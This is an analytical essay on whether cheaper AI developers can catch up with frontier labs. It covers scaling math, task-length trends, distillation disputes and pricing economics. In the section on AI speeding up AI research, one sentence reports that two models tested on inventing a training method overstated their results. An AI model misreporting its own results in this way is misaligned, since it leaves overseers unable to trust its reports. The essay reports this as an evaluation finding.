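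The number rises over time, as the paper argues it should, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two. Real users cannot see the probabilities and would need far more text. Two models that seem alike in conversation could still differ a good deal on work where small errors add up.

The fixed-budget developer's lag, measured in months, keeps growing. The developer moves along the leader's path at about half the leader's speed, so after ten years it reaches the point the leader reached after five, and after 20 years the point the leader reached after ten. But the benefit of being ahead shrinks, provided that loss is a good way to value it.

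By the same formula, however, a fast follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and spending that grows equally fast, would stay ln 10 / ln 14 = 0.87 years behind indefinitely, or about ten months. The best followers do somewhat better on most tests, presumably because they can also imitate the leaders, which the formula leaves out.

### Running a model is different from training one

Most people only need to run a model, and Gundlach and colleagues make a separate calculation for a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. The price of a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, and they infer that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. Under the standard recipe, a model nine times larger is also trained on nine times as much data, which takes 9 × 9 = 81 times the compute. Better algorithms multiply this by another 2.8, so the model this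 user can afford to run gains about 227-fold in effective training compute each year, while the frontier gains 14-fold. The gap closes completely before long, when the user can run the best model in existence.

This benefits users but does not help small developers train models. Someone still has to train the large model and then publish it, sell access to it, or distill it into a smaller one.

The paper uses data from Artificial Analysis to compare the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best at any price. It finds that their scores on MMLU-Pro converged quickly, though some of that convergence would have happened anyway because MMLU-Pro has a maximum score.

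The paper calls its data on training budgets inconclusive. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the paper compared open-weight models by number of parameters, and the gap appeared to be constant or growing. This does not by itself refute the theory, which predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak only around 2027. But the widest gap in the data fell in 2023 and 2024, which the theory did not predict.

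### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether the argument works for anything other than loss. Their five authors include all three who wrote the original paper. They treat a measure of performance as a function P(C) that is smooth and never falls as compute rises. The leader's compute after t years is b^t × C₀ and the fixed-budget developer's is a^t × C₀, where b > a > 1. The measure converges if

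P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every starting amount C₀ and every such a and b. The paper calls measures that converge "meek" and all others "mighty".

On any bounded measure, the gap between the leader and a fixed-budget developer eventually disappears, because the leader nears the ceiling first and the other developer gets there later. MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, is an example. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 43.9 percent for GPT-3, 86.4 for GPT-4, 88.7 for GPT-4o and 90.2 for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent. A developer whose model scores 85 percent can therefore hardly be more than eight points behind the leader, however much the leader spends.

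An unbounded measure converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of compute is t × ln b + ln C₀ for the leader and t × ln a + ln C₀ for the fixed-budget developer. The difference between these two values grows every year, so the gap in any measure proportional to log C grows without limit.

The ratio of the two budgets' logarithms, however, settles at ln b / ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. For growth factors of 14 and 3.92, the difference is ln(2.64 / 1.37) = 0.66. If a measure rises in proportion to log log C, the leader therefore stays ahead by a fixed amount forever.

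The general proof builds on this. Let D be the amount by which P rises for each unit of log log C. The two developers end up a constant distance apart on the log log scale, so the gap in P is roughly D times that distance. The gap vanishes only if D falls to zero, meaning that P grows more slowly than log log C. The theorem requires regular growth, which means that D must eventually move in only one direction. A measure that alternates forever between plateaus and jumps could behave differently.

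Few useful measures without a ceiling grow as slowly as the double logarithm of compute, which rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. In practice, then, the theorems imply that a small budget eventually catches up where performance has a ceiling and stays behind where it has none. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures also converge when compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, although they take longer.

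A measure can also level off even if it has no ceiling in principle. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of board games, where extra inference compute raises a program's rating only up to a point.

### One error rate, two measures

The same improvement can look bounded or unbounded depending on what is measured. If a task has n steps and a model fails at each step with probability ε, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. For a task of fixed length, this probability approaches 100 percent as ε falls toward zero.

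Now keep the success rate fixed, at q, and ask how long a task the model can manage:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

If a model has a small, independent chance ε of failing at each step, it can complete tasks of about 0.69 / ε steps with a 50 percent success rate. Halving ε doubles that length, which has no upper limit as ε approaches zero.

Suppose a leader's model fails at 0.1 percent of steps and a follower's at 1 percent. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99 and 90 percent of the time. The longest tasks they can complete half the time are 693 and 69 steps. If both developers then cut their error rates tenfold, success on the ten-step task rises to 99.9 and 99 percent, and the gap shrinks from nine points to one. But those maximum lengths rise to 6,931 and 693 steps, so the leader's advantage grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

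METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures task length by how long skilled people take to do the same work. Fogelson and colleagues start from METR's finding that the length of task models can finish half the time was doubling about every seven months and had reached roughly an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then imagine a fixed-budget developer who is level with the leaders at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and afterwards follows the same path at 55 percent of their speed. Their published constants give these results:

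| Date | Leaders' task length | Fixed-budget task length | Leaders' success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| March 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| March 2033 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

The paper presents its version of this exercise as a stylised estimate, not a forecast. Both measures come from a single trend, yet by 2033 the two developers are almost level on one-hour tasks while the leading one can take on projects more than 200 times as long.

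Which measure matters depends on the customer. A software engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours wants the work done between checks to be correct, and will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, while an engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep noticing the difference. The debates on export controls and dangerous capabilities also depend on whether a capability has to be the best available or only good enough.

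### Chess, and contests where only rank pays

Chess is a familiar example. People were once surprised that a computer could beat Garry Kasparov, and now any cheap smartphone can beat a world champion. Chess engines keep improving, but the improvement makes almost no difference against a human opponent.

Extra strength makes a great deal of difference against another engine. Leaving draws aside, the standard statistical model of games like these gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. An engine with 99 times the champion's strength beats the champion 99 percent of the time, and one with 9,999 times the champion's strength wins 99.99 percent of the time. The champion would struggle to tell the two engines apart, but the stronger one wins 99 percent of the games they play against each other. Win rates against a fixed opponent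 converge because they can't exceed 100 percent, but strength has no obvious limit, and studies of several board games have found that it rises as a power of training compute.

Some rewards depend only on who comes first. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Even on a measure where developers converge, the leader stays slightly ahead, so it could win every such contract while its margin shrinks to almost nothing. Their theorems do not cover this case because the reward depends on several developers' performance, not on one developer's compute. If chance affects who comes first, a leader with a narrow margin should win only slightly more than half the time, and the follower's share recovers.

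Gundlach and colleagues accept that contests are a problem for their original argument. A tiny difference in speed decides a sprint, and an AI system trying to win will look for situations its opponent handles badly. They add that diminishing returns may come back as players approach perfect play. That is plausible for a board game, but it is less clear what perfect play would mean in business or war.

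### Learning beyond human text

The loss formula assumes that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of text. Because there is only so much to learn from it, they all approach the same limit. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption, since a model can learn from its own attempts and acquire skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument still holds in that case.

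The shift toward reinforcement learning now accounts for a large share of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The leading models took a year from mid-2024 to improve by that much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pre-training even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important.

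METR's measurements of task length support the same conclusion. Suppose the error rate per step fell in proportion to the loss above the floor. Halving the error rate would then double the length of task a model can finish, but would take about 90 times the compute. A leader whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year would need 20 months for that, whereas task length has doubled about every seven months. By this simple estimate, lower loss explains only about a third of the growth in task length.

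None of this proves that the leaders will pull away. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* fitted the Epoch AI index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base models' loss and their release dates. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models. Smaller developers shared in the half of the progress that loss doesn't capture, partly because DeepSeek and others published their methods.

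### What OpenAI's loss figures add

Outsiders had to estimate the leaders' loss from formulas until November 2026, when OpenAI published its own measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that loss is the best single guide to progress because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If he is right, the original argument was right to use loss as its measure after all.

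But small differences in loss may matter a lot, so the gap of 0.09 that the formula leaves after ten years may not be negligible. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 0.08, slightly less than the ten-year gap. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase and the formula describes general text.

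OpenAI's curve also fits the theory poorly. If effective compute grows steadily, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, argues that the drop came about because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the drop is a one-off, and diminishing returns should resume. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One version of this objection is that recent models train on more code and so do better on a test made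 of code. Ivanov's finding that the type of text made little difference among open-weight models weakens that version.

### Methods that small developers do not get

If gw's explanation is right, the argument has a different weakness, which is that the original calculation gives everyone the same 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms each year. OpenAI could apply two years of its own research to its models, which a developer with $1,000 could not do. Leaders can keep their methods and data secret, and even published methods may help a small developer less, because some work better at large scale.

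In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) offer a rough check on the 2.8 figure. They trained small models using the public data and public designs of each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Over the period, better data helped as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better designs as much as 3.7 times. Multiplied together, these gains give a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. The tests were fairly easy and the results noisy, but the compute budgets were closer to a fixed-budget developer's than to a leader's.

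Suppose a fixed-budget developer gets this 1.9 while the leaders get 2.8. The gap in loss then peaks at about 0.30 instead of 0.20, after nearly four years, and is still 0.18 after ten years, twice the original figure. Fogelson and colleagues show that secrecy delays convergence but does not prevent it, as long as shared progress does not stop altogether.

### How long the wait could be

A convergence that takes decades would be little help to anyone planning now. Fogelson and colleagues warn that even on bounded measures the gap first grows and then shrinks, so the leaders may pull further ahead in the near term. In their METR example, the gap on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in autumn 2026 and falls below five points only around 2032. On four-hour tasks, it peaks at about 47 points around the start of 2028.

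The same pattern would hold for longer tasks, but later. Developers with fixed budgets would keep catching up on work that the leaders had mastered years before, and would keep falling behind on the longest projects any model could do. Over a five-year planning period, the leaders' advantage would look much the same as a permanent one.

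## What helps cheaper developers keep up, and what could leave them behind?

If computing power alone determined how far followers trail, one with a tenth of a leader's compute would be about ten months behind. The best followers trail by less than that on most tests, so something else narrows the gap. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that a mechanism can do this only if it helps followers more than leaders. If both get the same saving, the leader still has ten times the follower's compute.

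### Cheaper chips and cheaper running

Falling hardware prices do not help followers more than leaders. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year for both, and American leaders can buy newer chips than Chinese followers can legally import.

Low running costs are a little more useful to followers, because developers now run their models a great deal during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at each task, and generating them takes most of the compute, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A model that needs less compute to run therefore also needs less to improve. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) credits DeepSeek with two designs that reduce running costs. Multi-head latent attention compresses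 what the model stores about earlier text, and sparse attention restricts processing to the most relevant parts of that text. But DeepSeek published both designs, so leaders can adopt them too.

### Innovation under scarcity

Developers who are short of compute have a good reason to try risky ways to save it. A leader may spend many times more on a training run, so it would lose many times more if an untested recipe failed, and it may prefer to reuse what worked last time.

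Moonshot says that changes to the network's design made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, also said that a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as earlier methods got out of 40 trillion.

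Even if these figures are right, they do not show that followers innovate faster. K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3, and Gundlach and colleagues assume that everyone gains 2.8-fold a year. Ho expects leaders to innovate faster, if anything. Google and OpenAI came up with the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living.

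### Is there a "secret sauce"?

Mertens and colleagues tested whether some developers get more out of the same compute than others. They fitted one equation to the MMLU-Pro scores of their 809 models:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers share, across three periods between late 2022 and early 2025. The developer effect measures whatever one company does better than others with equal compute at the same time, such as choosing better data. The remainder belongs to the individual model. Any of these effects can be converted into the extra compute that would have raised scores equally:

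compute multiple = 10^(effect / 0.79)

The period effect reached 0.69, which gives the 7.5-fold shared gain. The same formula turns the study's developer effects into these multiples, compared with small developers:

| Developer | Effect | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | about 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | about 61 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | about 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | about 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | about 7 |
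| Meta | 0.54 | about 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | about 2 |

DeepSeek, the company best known for efficiency, has the smallest advantage of the ten major developers in the study. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are so uncertain that their true advantage could be zero. Nvidia's and Microsoft's huge multiples probably come partly from using larger models to build small ones. Nvidia made its small Minitron models by cutting down and distilling a bigger one, and Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models. The study counts the compute that went into the small models but not the compute that went into the larger models used to make them.

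Differences between developers mattered much less at the frontier. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30 to 85 percent, or 2.5 points of log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9 points, more than the entire improvement, while shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. A loss of 1.3 points partly offset these gains, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

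That result depends on an outsider's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. It also uses a slope of 0.79 that comes mostly from small models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47. At that rate, compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, which is still the largest part, but good methods could explain more of the gap. The study also excludes reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since.

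Efficiency matters far more below the frontier. If small developers are included, the least compute needed to score 15 percent fell nearly 8,000-fold during the study. Smaller developers are very good at reproducing old capabilities, but the study gives no sign that they have a secret technique the leaders lack.

### Copying ideas and buying data late

Followers do not need to invent a method if they can work out what a leader did, sometimes from very little information. In 2020 Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the rough outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the training compute.

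Leading developers also copy, and they may do it faster. Ho reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Chinese companies often publish their methods, so their work is easier to copy than the leaders' work. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in that time.

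Buying data late may favour followers more clearly. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* relays accounts of this practice from people in the industry, which it treats as anecdotal. A leading developer might pay $10 million for expertly labelled examples that nobody else may buy for one or two months. Companies such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax then buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. If these accounts are accurate, part of the lag is the time it takes for the exclusive period to end and for the follower to buy the data and train on it. Leaders cannot save money this way, because the discount is available only after another company has bought the data at the higher price.

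### Building on other developers' models

Small developers can build on open-weight models instead of pre-training their own. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. After outside developers noticed, Cursor said that about a quarter of the total compute had gone into the base model and the rest into its own training. By that estimate, starting from K2.5 reduced the compute Cursor had to supply by about a quarter. Cursor also avoided the experiments and failed runs behind K2.5, which are harder to count.

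Developers can also use text generated by an open-weight model to train their own. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its own model, Inkling, but began fine-tuning it on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's licence allows this, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit such use of their models' outputs.

Open weights help followers much more than leaders, who already have better models of their own. But they can only bring a developer up to the level of the best open-weight model, and somebody has to pay to develop that model first. Industry insiders quoted by AI Proem said that in China this was mostly DeepSeek, and that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were both built on its work. That seems exaggerated, at least for K2.5. According to Nvidia's documentation, Moonshot built it by further pre-training its own K2 model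 on about 15 trillion tokens, slightly more data than DeepSeek used for the whole of V3.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation originally meant training a small student model to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal all those probabilities, so a rival can only collect the model's finished answers and train on them. Many researchers prefer to call this training on synthetic data.

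It does not take much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what it used to pre-train V3. The students were existing open-weight models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI lists these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
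|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Student models keep most of their teacher's ability at easier mathematics, even when they are much smaller. The smallest student keeps 86 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 percent on the competition problems. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gets 25 percent, it scores less than nine points above chance. Even the largest student scores more than nine points below the teacher on these questions. A small model can hold less knowledge, and examples of good reasoning do not supply the missing knowledge.

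The saving in compute therefore depends on which abilities the developer wants to keep. Ho finds that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary ones to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. Ho guesses that overall, distillation can cut a follower's compute several-fold, which makes it the most powerful of the catch-up mechanisms.

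Distillation can show a model examples of good work, but to improve further the model has to learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, which the follower has to pay for. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows. It still helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs examples to start from.

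The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, reports that open projects have struggled to improve their student models by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller teacher sometimes works better.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies mostly sought Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools, and that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee, quoted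 in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic argued that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Interconnects drew a more modest conclusion from Anthropic's own numbers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. MiniMax and Moonshot together might have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, which could improve a model noticeably. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, by comparison, contained 20 billion. But using another model's answers to improve one's own is a hard research problem, and doing it carelessly can make the model worse.

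The dispute grew after K3 came out in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and US officials said that Moonshot had distilled models including Anthropic's Fable 5. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had gone public only on 1 July, so the accusation would mean the company had trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

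This reply was incomplete. Buntz noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026) that Fable 5 had first reached the public in June, before a US government directive took it offline. That still left only a few weeks, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. But Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models, and the timing of K3 does not rebut the accusation from February.

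Moonshot has denied that K3 is a distilled copy. According to 李, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, attacked Moonshot for releasing the weights but conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance. Ball's concession is better evidence than Moonshot's denial, since he had no reason to flatter a competitor.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations, saying that they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Xiaomi, of passing their own users' data to Claude. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its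 models on a wide scale.

Only the companies involved know how much of this data ended up in which model, but for strategy it is more useful to ask what would happen if the supply stopped. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks distillation helps start off a reasoning model but doubts that losing it would slow Chinese developers much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

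### Do the savings add up to tenfold?

Ho thinks they probably do not, but does not rule out a breakthrough that changes this and stresses that the evidence is thin.

In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the leaders' growth rate is 14-fold a year, which gives a rough idea of how much the savings shorten the ten-month lag. If distillation and borrowed models give a follower three- to fivefold savings, the remaining disadvantage is two- to 3.3-fold, equivalent to a lag of three to five and a half months.

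The best followers are two to four months behind on public tests at release. On private tests earlier this year, they were six to ten months behind, which is closer to the lag that compute alone would predict. This may be because distillation passes on the skills that well-known tests measure better than it passes on general ability, as the table of models distilled from R1 would suggest. Training models specifically to do well on public tests would produce the same pattern.

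### Bigger data centres and costlier experiments

The tenfold gap in compute may widen. Epoch AI tracked the ten language models with the most training compute in China and the ten with the most elsewhere. From late 2021 to January 2025, the Chinese group's compute grew 2.9-fold a year, while the other group's grew 4.8-fold. At those rates, a tenfold gap becomes 27-fold in two years. Another reasonable way of fitting the same data gives growth rates of 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold, which would widen the gap to only 15-fold over the same period.

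Ho guessed in April 2026 that the overall gap had not changed much, but saw reasons it might grow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and will hold millions of chips.

A developer with a larger cluster can also gain more from a new idea. Some algorithms, including the transformer, bring larger efficiency gains when training uses more compute. If a method made a follower's training twice as efficient and a leader's ten times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute would become a 50-fold gap in effective compute, even though both developers used the same method.

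Leaders can also afford more experiments. Developers often can't tell whether an idea works at large scale until they run a large test, and the results can be unpredictable. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, and after allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as those at the 10th percentile would have done with 41 times the compute. Some of that spread comes from models built for special purposes. To the extent that it comes from luck, a developer that can afford ten attempts is more likely to produce a very good model than a developer that can afford only one.

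But money does not guarantee good results. Google has more computing power than almost any competitor, yet its Gemini 4 Argon ranked below Moonshot's K3.1 Pro when it entered the Artificial Analysis index in October. FutureSearch (2026) does not expect a Gemini model to lead that index until about November 2027.

### Models that leaders keep to themselves

A leading developer can keep its best model private and still use it to train the next one. Interconnects reports that leading developers already generate training data with models that only their own staff can use. If the strongest models stayed private, followers would have to distill from weaker ones. This partly happened in June 2026, when Fable 5 was offline and OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 Sol only to trusted partners.

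Keeping its best model private for long would be expensive for a leading developer, because it earns money by selling access and risks losing customers to competitors that offer their best models. This might also set followers back less than expected, since they can often train effectively on the outputs of older or smaller models. Keeping a model's existence and methods secret would probably hurt followers more, because they copy faster once they know that something can be done.

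### AI that speeds up AI research

Leaders could pull away faster if their models made their own researchers more productive. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports that most people he meets at leading companies now write code entirely through AI systems. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction.

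More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

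The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true if AI is doing work that people would otherwise have done, which would keep progress on trend but not above it. Something may also have changed between October and November. Until the company publishes newer figures, the October measurements are stronger evidence than a remark in an interview.

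Epoch AI tested a harder part of AI R&D in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the method was not new to them. So by mid-2026 AI could run experiments and write code but was still poor at finding important new methods, though stronger models have come out since.

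If AI begins to speed up research substantially, leaders should gain more than followers because they get the best models first and can run more copies of them. Ho calls this a wildcard that could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same. Extra copies may help less than it seems, though, because researchers have to divide up work and combine the results. In a report, Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that this could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers. If research speed grew with the square root of the number of researchers, for instance, ten times as many would make it only about three times as fast.

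AI's effect on the lag could still be large. Suppose AI doubled the leaders' annual gain from better algorithms, from 2.8-fold to 5.6-fold, and did nothing for a follower that starts with a threefold disadvantage in effective compute. After two years, the disadvantage would be 12-fold and the lag would have grown from five months to nine. In practice, the follower would get some of the benefit, since it could use open-weight models as research assistants and copy whatever the leaders failed to keep secret.

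## What happens to prices, profits and market concentration?

Smaller developers now handle most of the traffic on the platforms that publish usage figures, but the leading developers still collect most of the money. Close competition has made routine work very cheap, while customers still pay a lot for work that only the best models can do.

### What a better model can charge

Suppose a company has a task that is worth V dollars if a model gets it right and nothing if it does not. The leader's model succeeds with probability p and the follower's with probability q. Using the leader's model raises the expected value of each attempt by V × (p − q), so the company will pay at most that much on top of the follower's price:

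highest premium = V × (p − q)

| Task | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Highest premium per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, worth $10, wide gap | 90% | 70% | $2.00 |
| Routine, narrower gap | 95% | 90% | $0.50 |
| Routine, almost no gap | 99% | 98% | $0.10 |
| Hard, worth $500, only the leader can do it | 40% | 0% | $200 |
| Hard, once the follower can do it too | 60% | 50% | $50 |

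The premium on the routine task falls by 95 percent, even though the leader's model keeps improving. The premium on the hard task stays at $200 until the follower's model begins to succeed at it.

The premium lasts longer where mistakes are expensive. If a wrong answer on the routine task costs $490 to fix, the company has $500 at stake on each attempt, and a difference of one percentage point in the success rate is worth $5. The premium disappears sooner where the company can check answers cheaply, because it can run the follower's model again after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 70 percent chance of success, at least one of two attempts will succeed 91 percent of the time, slightly better than one attempt at 90 percent. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the follower's model can never do.

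The formula gives the maximum premium. If two leading developers have equally good models, they will undercut each other's prices, however far behind the followers are.

### Why a fast follower makes development costs hard to recover

A developer pays the same to create a model whether it has one customer or a million. Suppose development costs $1 billion and each task costs $0.50 to run:

average cost = development cost / number of tasks + running cost

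A leader that sells two billion tasks has an average cost of $1.00 per task. A rival that spends as much on development but sells only 100 million tasks has an average cost of $10.50, so it cannot match the leader's price without losing money. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that costs like these push the market for the most capable models toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. It expected intense competition among less capable models.

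A follower that reproduces the model for $50 million reaches the same $1.00 average cost with only 100 million tasks. A hosting company that downloads open weights has no development cost, so competition between hosts pushes the price toward $0.50.

The leader also has less time to earn its money back. If it sells 100 million routine tasks a month at the $2.00 premium, it brings in $200 million a month and repays the $1 billion in five months. But if the follower almost catches up after three months, the premium drops to $0.10 and monthly income to $10 million, so the remaining $400 million takes 40 months to recover. If the leader can also sell a million hard tasks a month at a premium of $200, it recovers that $400 million in about two months.

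Leaders therefore need a steady supply of work that followers' models cannot yet do. If that work runs out, the companies most likely to keep funding frontier models are those with large profits from other businesses, such as Google and Amazon. Fast imitation could make the market for ordinary models more competitive while leaving fewer companies developing frontier models.

### What customers pay

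OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models with one account. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found that the list prices of closed models were a median of 5.6 times those of open-weight ones. It detected no change in this ratio since 2023, but its estimate of the trend is so imprecise that the ratio could be shrinking by nearly a quarter or growing by more than 80 percent a year.

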